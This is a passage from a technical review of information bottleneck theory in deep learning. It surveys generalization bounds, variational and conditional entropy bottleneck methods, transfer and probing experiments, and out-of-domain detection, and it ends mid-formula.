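Dubois and colleagues measure how close features come to being minimal relative to a family of classifiers V. They give the examples within each class arbitrary new labels and test how well a classifier in V can learn them from the features. No classifier in V could learn such labels from minimal features. Their objective uses the average usable information about these labels in place of I(X;T).

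In the sorted numbering of the photographs, the cats are at 1 to 4. Suppose V contains the predictors that split the numbers at one point. If the cats' arbitrary labels are A, A, B, B, the best split gives 1 bit of information about them. If the labels are A, B, A, B, the best split gives 0.31 bits. If all four cats have the same feature value, the feature gives 0 bits about any labeling.

Dubois and colleagues prove that when each input has one correct label and the features are sufficient and minimal relative to V, any classifier in V with the lowest possible training loss also has the lowest possible loss on new data. For example, a classifier that cannot distinguish a new cat from the training cats has to treat them alike. But the features must be minimal for all possible inputs, so the network that computes them must already group new cats with the training cats. The theorem does not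 show how training on a finite sample produces such a network.

To test the idea, they trained networks to produce CIFAR-10 features under various penalties and then froze the features. They searched for a classifier that fitted the training images but did as badly as possible on the test images. If the features prevent overfitting, even this classifier should do well. The table gives its test loss and that of an average classifier:

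| How the features were trained | Worst classifier | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Approximate penalty on I(X;T) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Penalty on usable within-class information | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Stronger penalties steadily narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but beyond a certain strength the features also lost much of their label information. Dubois and colleagues designed the penalty to rule out bad classifiers, and it did this better than the other methods. But it did slightly worse than dropout in standard classification experiments.

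A further experiment is closer to the original claim because its networks were trained without this penalty. Dubois and colleagues trained 562 convolutional networks to the same low training loss, varying depth, width, regularization and other settings. Networks with more usable within-class information tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.47, meaning that in about 74% of pairs, the network with more such information had the larger gap. The best of four established predictors had a correlation of 0.39 on the same networks.

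The result supports a revised version of the claim that compression helps networks generalize, in which detail is harmful only if the rest of the network can use it. The result is a correlation, and settings such as dropout could affect both quantities. It also provides little evidence about I(X;T), because a network can keep every detail of its input and still come close to the new standard if V cannot use that detail.

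### Both measures during training

In the master's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry* (Chalmers University of Technology), Cheong (2025) tracked class scatter and usable within-class information layer by layer in a larger and a smaller convolutional network, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST. For V, Cheong used all the layers after the one being measured and trained new copies of them after every epoch.

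All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 62.6% to 91.0%. None showed a compression phase in usable information. In the larger network, the information about arbitrary labels quickly reached its maximum of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in the first two layers and stayed low in the third. In the smaller network, this information rose during training in one layer on each dataset.

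Scatter relative to the distances between class means fell by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer, while usable information dropped suddenly. Cheong suggests that part of this drop may come from the choice of V. After the first layer, V consists of most of the network, which can memorize arbitrary labels. After the third, V is a linear classifier with only 2,570 weights in the larger network, which may be too weak to learn arbitrary labels whatever the features contain.

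Scatter was lower on the training images than on the test images. The difference grew with the generalization gap in only one of the four cases, the smaller network on CIFAR-10, which overfitted the most. Cheong concludes that neither kind of compression is necessary for generalization. But training lasted at most 50 epochs, compared with 300 or more for Papyan and colleagues, so compression could still have appeared later. The thesis does not contradict the correlation that Dubois and colleagues found, because it followed a few networks through training, while Dubois and colleagues compared many finished ones.

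### Information from inputs taken together

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use synergy, which is information that several inputs give only in combination. For example, suppose a label is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function). Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

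For N inputs, such as the pixels of an image, let Xᵢ be one input and X₋ᵢ all the others. The new complexity term is

(1/2N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)]

Q is a variable built from the network's output and the correct label. It gives more weight to outputs and labels that occur together more often than chance would predict. If the network predicts perfectly, Q can be treated as the label. The term is then 0 for the XOR label, but 0.5 bits for a label that copies the first bit. A low value means predictions depend on inputs in combination.

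Westphal and colleagues repeated the experiments of Saxe and colleagues with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish. Binned I(X;T) in the final layer fell only with tanh, while the new term fell with all five. The new term does not contain T, and once a network predicts perfectly, the term's value depends only on the dataset. Two networks that predict perfectly on the same dataset therefore end with the same value, even if one keeps the whole image until its last layer and the other discards most of it in the first. The fall in the new term therefore does not show that the hidden layers of ReLU networks compress.

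The new term also depends on the estimator in larger networks. Westphal and colleagues reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 50 numbers and found that the term fell in trained ResNets of four depths when they estimated it by binning. They found no interpretable pattern with a kernel estimator or with one based on normal distributions. The binned estimates used 5,000 images and 30 bins per number, so nearly every image probably had its own combination of bins. I(X₋ᵢ;Q) would then equal the entropy of Q.

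They argue that synergy improves generalization and report a correlation of −0.79 between a synergy measure and the generalization gap across ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. This measure differs from the complexity term. They train a "teacher" network on randomly cropped and flipped images, then train a "student" network to predict the teacher's outputs from the unaltered images alone. They count the share of the output information that the student cannot predict as synergy between the image and the random changes.

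But that share can be high without any synergy. If a teacher's output indicated only whether an image had been flipped, the student could predict none of this from the unaltered image, so the measure would be at its maximum even though the output depended on the flip alone, not on the image and the flip together. The correlation may therefore show that networks generalize better when their outputs respond more to cropping and flipping, rather than when there is more synergy.

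The theoretical argument has a similar gap. Westphal and colleagues show that, for a fixed total amount of information, more synergy leaves less information in the output about the input alone and about the noise alone. Following the bottleneck literature, they take the first reduction to be good for generalization, which assumes the claim in dispute. They take the second as a sign that noise barely changes the output, but noise can change the output even when the noise alone gives no information about it. For example, if a network outputs whether a random string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, flipping any bit changes the answer, but knowing which bit flipped doesn't help predict the answer.

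## Generalization proofs and networks trained to compress

Comparing trained networks cannot establish that compression helps them generalize, because settings that change how much a network compresses usually also change how well it generalizes. Proofs and interventions are more direct. A proof can show that compressed features limit the error on new data, and an intervention adds a penalty on information to the training loss and measures the effect.

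### Bounds for an encoder fixed in advance

The proofs concern the generalization gap, which is a network's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training set. The bound by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby behind the 2015 argument limits something else, the error in estimating label information from a sample. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a bound on the gap itself. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, it reads

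gap ≤ √((2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.10 if the features hold 10 bits of information about the input. At 20 bits the bound is 3.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, point out that the proof was incomplete. The proof also treated the encoder, the part of the network that computes T from X, as independent of the training set. In practice the encoder learns from the training set, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample for that case in 2020.

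An encoder that memorizes its training set can violate the proposed bound. Suppose there are a trillion possible images, half of cats and half of dogs, and a million of them form the training set. The encoder outputs 1 for the dogs in the training set and 0 for every other image. A classifier that maps 1 to "dog" and 0 to "cat" makes no training errors, but it labels practically every new dog a cat, so the gap is 0.5. Because the encoder almost always outputs 0, I(X;T) is only about 0.00001 bits, and the bound would limit the gap to about 0.0015.

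Other early bounds avoid this mistake but need too much data. According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, a 2018 bound by Vera and colleagues is useful only if the number of examples far exceeds the square of the number of possible inputs. The 2017 task has 4,096 possible inputs, so the bound would need far more than 17 million examples.

### A bound for learned encoders

Kawaguchi and colleagues add a term for what the encoder has learned from its training set. Leaving out smaller terms and constant factors, their bound is

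gap ≲ √((I(X;T|Y) + I(w;D)) / n)

Here I(X;T|Y) is the within-class surplus in the trained network's features, and I(w;D) is the information the encoder's weights hold about the training set. I(w;D) is high if different training sets produce recognizably different encoders.

The memorizing encoder has almost no surplus, but its weights must record which dogs were in the training set. That takes about 10.7 million bits, more than ten per training image, so the bound no longer guarantees a small generalization gap.

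The bound holds for every layer at once, so the layer where it is smallest gives the best guarantee. Deeper layers usually have a lower surplus, but they depend on more weights, which can hold information about the training set. If the encoder was trained on a separate dataset and stays frozen, I(w;D) is zero and only the surplus remains.

For a frozen encoder, the main term grows with the square root of the surplus, whereas the 2019 proposal grew exponentially with I(X;T). The omitted factors can be large, however, which offsets some of the improvement. The theorem allows T to be the input itself. In the cat and dog example, the surplus is then about 39 bits, I(w;D) is zero, and the main term is 0.005. The memorizing classifier has a gap of 0.5, so the omitted factors must raise the limit about a hundredfold. Since they grow at most logarithmically with n, they must depend strongly on the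 number of possible inputs.

The theorem assumes finitely many inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer, which keeps the information finite. For other cases, Kawaguchi and colleagues compute the information after rounding the features into bins and add 2C to the bound, where C is the most that the rounding can change the loss. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so choosing convenient bins can't make the guarantee arbitrarily good.

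A small value of the bound is sufficient for a small gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling this information is one way to control generalization error and isn't necessary. A network like i-RevNet, which keeps its whole input until the last step, can have a large surplus in its hidden layers and still do well on new images. Even when the bound is small, the network may generalize for some other reason, such as a simple decision rule. A small gap also doesn't mean good performance, since a network that gives every input the same output has no surplus and no gap.

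### Tests of the bound's terms

To see whether these quantities predict the gap in practice, Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated them in several groups of networks. The first group classified points in a plane into five clusters, with only 50 training points, and its training procedure held the estimated I(X;T) roughly constant. They trained 216 such networks and kept the 180 that fitted the training set well enough. The table gives rank correlations with the gap in loss:

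| Networks | Surplus | Information in the weights | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 cluster classifiers | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 72 on MNIST | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 72 on FashionMNIST | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The sum predicts best in every row, as the theorem would suggest, but in the first three rows this depends on rescaling. The estimates for the weights were on a different scale from the surplus, so Kawaguchi and colleagues rescaled them to have the same average. The theorem doesn't include this rescaling, and without it the sum predicted worse than the surplus alone in all three rows.

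The CIFAR-10 result needed no rescaling, but training loss, a simpler measure, also correlated with the gap. Its rank correlation was −0.81, so networks that fitted their training images more closely had larger gaps. Training accuracy ranged from 54% to 100%, and the information estimates may therefore partly track how closely each network had fitted its data. The surplus averaged over layers, rather than taken from the best layer, also reached a correlation of 0.85 without using the weights.

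These tests concern the ranking of networks, not the guarantee. For the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest test loss, the smallest sum over the layers was about 21,500, while the training set had 15,000 images. This makes the main term about 1 or more, which guarantees nothing about the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A further experiment used binned features, with ten bins per neuron, in networks without noise. Kawaguchi and colleagues report 216 networks, although the settings they list combine to 162. Half of them trained with an explicit bottleneck penalty from *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), by Kirsch, Lyle and Gal. The rank correlations with the gap were:

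| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T) | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Surplus I(X;T\|Y) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Information in the weights | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Surplus plus rescaled weight information | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Kawaguchi and colleagues describe feature compression as a reasonable predictor of the generalization gap without the penalty, though the correlation was a modest 0.33. With the penalty, none of the measures predicted the gap. The penalty may have made the networks' information or gaps more alike, which would weaken any correlation. Training may also have lowered the measured information in ways unrelated to overfitting. Either way, a low value is much less informative about a network trained to produce it.

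### The variational information bottleneck

The direct way to test compression is to train a network to compress, but calculating I(X;T) requires the overall distribution of the features, which is too complicated to compute in a large network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each term of the objective with a bound that is easy to compute.

Their encoder is noisy. For each input, a network outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every feature, and the feature is

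t = μ(x) + σ(x)ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise makes I(X;T) finite for continuous inputs. Since ε does not depend on the weights, ordinary gradient methods can adjust both μ and σ.

The goal is to maximize I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T), where λ is 1/β in the notation of the 1999 objective.

1. Label information equals H(Y) minus the uncertainty about the label given the features. Any decoder q(y|t) that guesses label probabilities from the features has an average loss at least as large as that uncertainty. Therefore I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t). H(Y) is fixed, so improving this bound means minimizing the usual classification loss.
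2. Information about the input is the average divergence D[p(t|x) ‖ p(t)] between the features' distribution for one input and their distribution over all inputs. Replacing the unknown p(t) with any chosen reference distribution r(t) can only increase this average. Therefore I(X;T) ≤ average of D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)].
3. Combining the two bounds gives the training loss, the average over examples of

−log q(y|t) + λ D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)]

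Alemi and colleagues chose a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for r. The penalty for one feature is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) in nats. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the feature is pure noise. At μ = 2 and σ = 1 it is 2.9 bits, and at μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 it is 5.5 bits. The penalty thus pulls the means together and keeps the noise from vanishing.

The penalty can differ greatly from the information it replaces. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the feature has a mean of 2 for one and −2 for the other, with σ = 1 for both. The feature holds about 0.91 bits of information about the input, but the penalty is 2.9 bits. If the network halves both the means and the noise, the information stays the same and the penalty falls to 1.2 bits. Training can therefore lower the penalty without discarding any information about the input.

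### Accuracy and resistance to attacks

On MNIST, the method had a test error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without regularization and 1.34% with dropout. The best earlier regularizer in the comparison reached 1.17%, a difference of four images out of 10,000. Alemi and colleagues do not claim to have found the best regularizer. The error increased sharply when λ rose above about 0.01, because the features could no longer distinguish the ten digits.

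For ImageNet, they did not train on the images directly. They took 1,536 features per image from a finished classifier with 80.4% accuracy and trained a few new layers on top:

| New layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without noise or penalty | 78.75% |
| With a noisy layer, λ = 0 | 78.87% |
| With a noisy layer, λ = 0.01 | 80.12% |

The penalty clearly helped the new layers, but the original classifier was still slightly better than any of them. Alemi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect settings or too little training. Using the upper bound, they put the information in the features at about 45 bits with the penalty and over 10,000 without it. In principle, 20 bits are enough to identify each of the roughly one million training images, so the 45-bit figure does not show that the features were close to minimal.

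The gains were larger against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. An attack altered 30 ImageNet images to try to make the classifiers label them "soccer ball". It succeeded on all 30 against both the original classifier and the new layers without noise. Against the network with the penalty, it changed the label on all 30 images, but to "soccer ball" on only 17. Its changes to the images were also larger for this network, with an average size of 43.3 compared with 14.4 for the original classifier.

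Some of the resistance to attack had little to do with compression. On MNIST, a strong attack reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, while the noisy networks kept a surprising amount of their accuracy even as λ approached zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of a Gaussian encoder followed by their classifier, which is approximately quadratic in its input. Earlier theoretical work had shown that quadratic classifiers can resist attacks better than linear ones.

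Compression also doesn't imply robustness in principle. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, note that the bottleneck objective is unchanged by any rescaling of the input. Squeezing the data along one direction makes a change of a given size in that direction more harmful, but the objective still selects the same features. They therefore add a separate penalty on how strongly the features' distribution responds to small changes in the input, and prove that limiting this sensitivity also limits I(X;T). The converse fails, since the class map has the lowest possible surplus but can still jump from "cat" to "dog" after a tiny change in the image. They also warn that many defenses against attacks looked promising but were later broken.

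### A reference distribution for each class

A single reference distribution penalizes features even for separating the classes. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, avoids this by penalizing the within-class surplus:

I(X;T|Y) − γ I(T;Y)

With γ = β − 1, this is the 1999 objective in another form, so the ideal features are the same. The approximation differs because it compares each input's features with a learned reference b(t|y) for its class. If two classes have means of 2 and −2, both with σ = 1, each class can match its own reference exactly, and the penalty is zero instead of 2.9 bits.

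Fischer reports that networks near the minimal sufficient point can be more accurate than networks that keep more or less information. The networks near that point also resisted attacks better and did not memorize random labels. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* suggests that the advantage over the earlier method may come from more flexible reference distributions rather than a better principle.

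In its simplest version, the method is a small change to an ordinary classifier. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the features f(x) just before the final linear classifier. On average, the penalty is then

(1/γ) × ½‖f(x) − m_y‖²

where m_y is a learned center for class y that moves toward the average of the class's features. This is a direct penalty on the scatter within each class, the same quantity that shrinks in neural collapse. At test time they remove the noise.

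They trained 25 such networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalty strengths. The networks with the strongest penalties did no better than guessing. The others reached 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a network without noise or penalty. Under an attack that limits the total size of the change, the best of them kept over 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for a network trained specifically on examples of a different attack. Resistance generally increased with penalty strength, but it also depended on the architecture. Networks with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations, rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under a second kind of attack.

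The same work includes 86 ImageNet networks, 80 of them trained with the penalty. Fischer and Alemi report that the networks trained with the penalty were more accurate on ordinary test images and more robust. For each design, they compared the most accurate of ten penalty strengths with a single standard network, and this selection slightly favors the penalty. Still, this is much stronger evidence than the 2016 result, because the whole network was trained with the penalty.

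More recent studies have mostly changed how the bottleneck is approximated or what it is used for. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) reports better accuracy and robustness than earlier variants, but only on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) examines training with wrong labels and compares 16 other methods on small image collections and graphs. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a variational bottleneck to detect hallucinations in models that describe images, so it does not test how a bottleneck affects the way those models learn. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) argues that the usual penalty also removes informative secondary features, which would limit generalization when data are scarce.

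### Sudden jumps as β changes

The strength of the penalty is hard to choose because the features do not always change smoothly with it. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) trained separate networks at many values of β on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. As β increased, accuracy rose in jumps, and the information the features held about the input and the label changed abruptly at the same points.

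When every label is correct, the optimum switches at β = 1 from a single point to the class map. Noisy labels spread this switch over several values of β. Wu and Fischer prove that a jump occurs when

β = 1/ρ²

Here ρ is the strongest correlation that remains between any function of the input and any function of the label once the features are known. If two classes are equally common and 20% of the labels are flipped, then ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 at the start, when the features contain nothing, so the network learns nothing until β reaches 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8. With 10% flipped, learning starts at β ≈ 1.6.

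Classes with noisier labels should therefore appear later. In an experiment with four MNIST digits, the classes appeared in order of increasing label noise, although one appeared at a lower β than predicted. For CIFAR-10, the theory predicted nine jumps, which matched many of the visible ones. Wu and Fischer conjecture that the number of jumps is at most the number of classes minus one.

A slightly stronger penalty can thus remove a whole class rather than a little irrelevant detail. The jumps also differ from the compression phase claimed in 2017 because they appear between networks trained at different values of β, not during a single training run.

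### Whether compression deserves the credit

Amjad and Geiger argue that these successes do not come from the information bottleneck principle. In a network without noise, the original objective is usually either infinite or constant except for sudden jumps, so it has no useful gradient to guide training.

Amjad and Geiger argue that the practical methods work because they depart from the principle. Noise forces the classes apart, since it would make nearby features from different classes hard to distinguish. The classification loss includes a decision rule, so it favors features that the final classifier can use. The approximate penalty, unlike I(X;T), depends on where the features lie and favors compact clusters. Amjad and Geiger conclude that it may be better to design penalties that encourage such properties directly.

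Kawaguchi and colleagues answer part of this criticism by treating infinite information as a special case, because computers use finitely many numbers and some ReLU networks have finite information even with continuous inputs. This defends using the information in a generalization bound, but it does not provide a gradient for training, because with finitely many numbers the objective still changes only in steps.

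The experiments only partly separate the explanations. In the 2016 ImageNet test, the noisy layer alone added 0.12 percentage points and the penalty another 1.25, which seems to credit the penalty. But without the penalty, training tends to shrink the noise almost to zero, so the comparison changed the noise as well. The CIFAR-10 networks of Fischer and Alemi are a better test because the noise had a fixed variance. Resistance to attacks still increased with the penalty, so the mere presence of noise cannot explain all of it. (A network can, however, weaken fixed noise by making its features larger, which the penalty discourages within each class.)

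Noise can also be useful without any penalty on the features. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) found that ResNets whose weights vary randomly during training settled in flatter regions of the loss than ordinary networks did. Earlier work associates flatness with better generalization and robustness. This result supports Amjad and Geiger indirectly, since the noise was in the weights and not in the features.

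A narrower form of their criticism holds up. The penalty itself provides some benefit, but it measures how scattered the features are within each class, relative to the noise. No experiment here lowered I(X;T) without also changing how the features were arranged, so the benefit could come from tighter clusters as easily as from lost information.

### Implications for networks trained without a penalty

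Adding a compression penalty to the training loss can improve a network, but this does not show that ordinary training compresses features or that compression is why ordinary networks generalize. Likewise, the fact that dropout reduces overfitting does not show that networks trained without it switch off their own neurons.

If anything, the gains count against the claim that ordinary training already finds nearly minimal features. If it did, a penalty on surplus information would have little to remove. The digit experiments by Kolchinsky and colleagues also count against this claim, since even a weak penalty removed a large surplus that ordinary training had left in the features.

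## Tests of features on new tasks and unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training leaves surplus information in features that does not help predict the original label but can matter when the task changes. Researchers can therefore test whether compression is complete, without estimating I(X;T), by training a new classifier on the features to predict something the label does not determine. If the features held only what the label requires, the classifier could do no better than guess. Beating that baseline shows that the features hold surplus information, but failing to beat it does not show that they lack it, because the information may be in a form the classifier cannot use.

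### Transfer during training

Schneider and Prabhushankar found that features tended to be most useful for new tasks well before training ended. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, report a similar pattern and attribute it to compression. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each epoch, they froze the network and trained a new classifier on its features for two other image collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. They also measured how well the features separated the original classes by checking whether a test image's nearest neighbor belonged to the same class and how well automatic clustering recovered the classes.

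The features became more discriminative throughout, but accuracy on the new collections peaked around the middle of training and then declined. The same peak appeared with three other networks and four more collections. Performance on the CIFAR-100 test images kept improving, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline.

Cui and colleagues estimated mutual information with a second network, which learns to tell real pairs of images and features from mismatched pairs. The better this network does, the higher the estimate. On CIFAR-100, I(T;Y) rose quickly and I(X;T) then fell slowly. On the two new collections, I(X;T) also fell, but I(T;Y) peaked and then declined along with accuracy. They call this over-compression, meaning that the network discards detail that the new tasks require but CIFAR-100 does not.

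The true I(X;T) of a deterministic ResNet18 cannot fall in this way. The estimate depends on what a four-layer network can learn in 10,000 steps, so it is closer to a measure of usable information. The detail probably remained in the features but became harder to extract.

Cui and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss. They saved the features from a first stage of training and added a term to the loss in a second stage. The term is low when an image's current features resemble its own saved features more than those of any other training image. If L is its average value in bits and N is the number of training images, then

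I(T_saved;T) ≥ log₂ N − L

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so when L is near zero the right-hand side is about 15.6 bits, which is enough to identify every image. The term therefore pushes the features toward being complete for the input, at least on the training set. A similar term in the first stage keeps the saved features from losing too much detail.

With both terms, accuracy on the new collections no longer declined late in training. The table compares finished networks, with results in percent. The networks in the last three rows were first trained on ImageNet.

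| Task | Ordinary training | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Bird species, frozen features | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Aircraft models, frozen features | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Object detection (average precision) | 38.2 | 39.5 |

The gains on new tasks are modest, so over-compression did these networks little harm. The first two rows show a more surprising result: accuracy on the original task rose slightly when training worked against compression. It should have fallen if compression were the reason that networks generalize. However, the added terms also spread the features of different images apart, so the benefit could come from how the features are arranged and not from the extra detail.

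### Probing for what the label does not require

The surplus in a feature is the information it holds beyond what is necessary, and Sevetlidis (2026) argues in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* that what is necessary depends on the loss as well as the label. Suppose the probability that a label is 1 is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. A system has to distinguish the two inputs if it must report the probability, but not if it only has to name the more likely label.

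Sevetlidis calls a representation Bayes-sufficient for a loss if some rule can compute the best possible answer from it. When each input has a single best answer, the representation is also Bayes-minimal if it distinguishes only between inputs whose best answers differ. For the usual classification loss, the best answer is the full list of class probabilities, so the sufficient representations are the same as in the information bottleneck. For accuracy, the best answer is only the most likely class, so the representation needs to make fewer distinctions.

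An artificial task illustrates the difference. Each input has a sign and one of five levels. For positive inputs, the label is 1 with probability 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. For negative inputs, the probabilities are one minus these. A representation that keeps only the sign allows the best possible accuracy, 75%, but holds 0.19 of the 0.27 bits of information available about the label.

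Sevetlidis trained encoders on noisy inputs generated from this task, some to predict the more likely label and others to predict its probability. Sevetlidis then trained new classifiers, called probes, to recover the sign and the level from the frozen features. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over 30 runs. Random guessing gets the level right 20% of the time.

| Encoder | Sign | Level |
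|---|---|---|
| Trained on the likely label, narrow | 100% | 20.0% |
| Trained on the likely label, wide | 100% | 31.3% |
| Trained on the probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% |
| Trained on the probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% |
| Random weights, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% |

The narrow encoder trained on the likely label came close to the bottleneck ideal for that target, since the probes recovered the sign perfectly but could not recover the level at all. The wide encoder kept some information about the level, although its target did not require it. Training a wide encoder on the likely label lowered the probes' accuracy on the level only from 34.7%, the figure for random weights, to 31.3%. Most of the narrow encoder's loss of information about the level therefore depended on its limited capacity.

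### Families, genera and species

A second experiment by Sevetlidis used photographs from the iNaturalist image collection, covering 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so a network trained to name families does not have to distinguish species within a family.

All the trained networks started from a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet. Their features consisted of either 512 numbers (wide) or 64 (bottleneck). Linear probes then tried to name the family, genus and species from the frozen features:

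| Features | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training only | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Trained on families, wide | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Trained on families, bottleneck | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Trained on species, wide | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |
| Trained on species, bottleneck | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |

The bottleneck trained on families was the best at identifying families but lost much of the detail about species. The small number of features cannot fully explain this loss, because the bottleneck trained on species also had 64 features and reached 0.515 on species. With so few features, the training target determined which information the network kept.

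But even the family bottleneck was far from minimal. The probe named the species correctly 31.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Part of that accuracy comes from knowing the family, so Sevetlidis also restricted the probe's choices to species in the true family. Guessing would then be right about 14% of the time, while the probe reached 36.6% on the family bottleneck, 49.8% on the wide family network and 62.5% on the wide species network. The first two results show that features trained only on families still held a within-class surplus.

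In the wide network, training on families reduced the accuracy for species only slightly, from 0.462 to 0.429. The network had already learned rich features from ImageNet, so this drop measures how much further training removed from them. A network trained on families from random weights might never learn to distinguish species as well.

### Detecting images from another domain

Missing detail could also matter when a network receives an image unlike anything in its training data. A classifier for tissue slides should reject a handwritten digit, but it can do so only if its features distinguish the digit from tissue. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that training on a single kind of image, or domain, removes the information needed to make that distinction.

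The argument splits the input into two independent parts, X_class and X_dom. The first determines the label within the training data, and the second indicates the domain. The theorem states that any sufficient representation which minimizes I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) has

I(X_dom;T) = 0

Since X_dom does not help to predict the label within the training data, this is close to Achille and Soatto's result about nuisances.

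The theorem assumes full minimality, which ordinary training does not guarantee and the iNaturalist networks did not reach. It also has a gap that matters for its intended use, because mutual information over the training data does not determine what the network computes for inputs outside that data, such as a digit. Every training image comes from the same domain, so the domain label has zero entropy in the training data, and even the raw image holds 0 bits about it.

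For networks that compress only partly, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which relates a detector's error rate to the minimum information its features must hold. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common. If a detector is wrong 10% of the time, its features must hold at least 0.53 bits about which images are familiar. If it is wrong half the time, this minimum is zero, but the features may still hold the whole bit in a form the detector doesn't use.

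The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, leaves and playing cards. Each network trained on two thirds of a dataset's classes. Detectors then had to flag as unfamiliar any images from the remaining classes or from other domains, such as digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. The table gives the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, averaged over ten of the datasets. A perfect detector scores 0%, and random guessing scores 95%. All rows use DINOv2, an image model already trained on a wide variety of images, either unchanged or after further training on the single domain.

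| Features | Detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| After further training | Confidence of the classifier | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| After further training | Distance to nearest training images | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| After further training | Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Original | Distance to nearest training images | 79.7% | 0.9% |

(Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the class means, relative to how much the features normally vary.)

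The second and fourth rows are the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. With the same network design and kind of detector, training on one domain raised the error on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% but made held-out classes easier to detect.

The first and third rows are evidence against a complete collapse. The network's own confidence was poor at identifying unfamiliar inputs, but a distance measure applied to its features did much better. The difference was larger in a ResNet50 trained on kidney tissue, where the error on other domains was 76.6% with confidence and 3.8% with Mahalanobis distance. Features with no domain information could not have produced the 3.8% error. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that its experiments do not measure I(X_dom;T) directly.

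Its remedy is to use both sets of features. A first detector rejects images that lie far from the training data in the original DINOv2 features, and a second examines the rest with the trained features. When both detectors used nearest-neighbor distances, the error on other domains fell from 25.4% to 3.2%, while the error on held-out classes rose from 61.9% to 65.2%. The first detector works poorly if the training data contain outliers. In a dataset of rocks, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop widened the range of images it accepted as familiar.

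### Maximal coding rate reduction

Under the main rival principle, the loss of detail is a flaw in the objective. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, argue that minimal features are less robust and transfer less well because they are suited only to predicting one label. Buchanan and colleagues, whose textbook develops the idea further, regard neural collapse as an example of this loss. They want the features of each class to lie in a low-dimensional space, separate from those of other classes, but to vary as much as possible within it. Features for telling apples from oranges, for example, should reflect shape and leaves as well as color.

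The principle measures how widely features spread by the number of bits needed to record them with a precision ε. Let Z be a matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of N examples, each with d numbers. The coding rate, in bits per example, is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / (Nε²)) ZZᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The formula has the same form as the one for information in a linear network with Gaussian noise, and the precision takes the place of the noise. If Z_k contains the N_k examples of class k, the objective is to maximize

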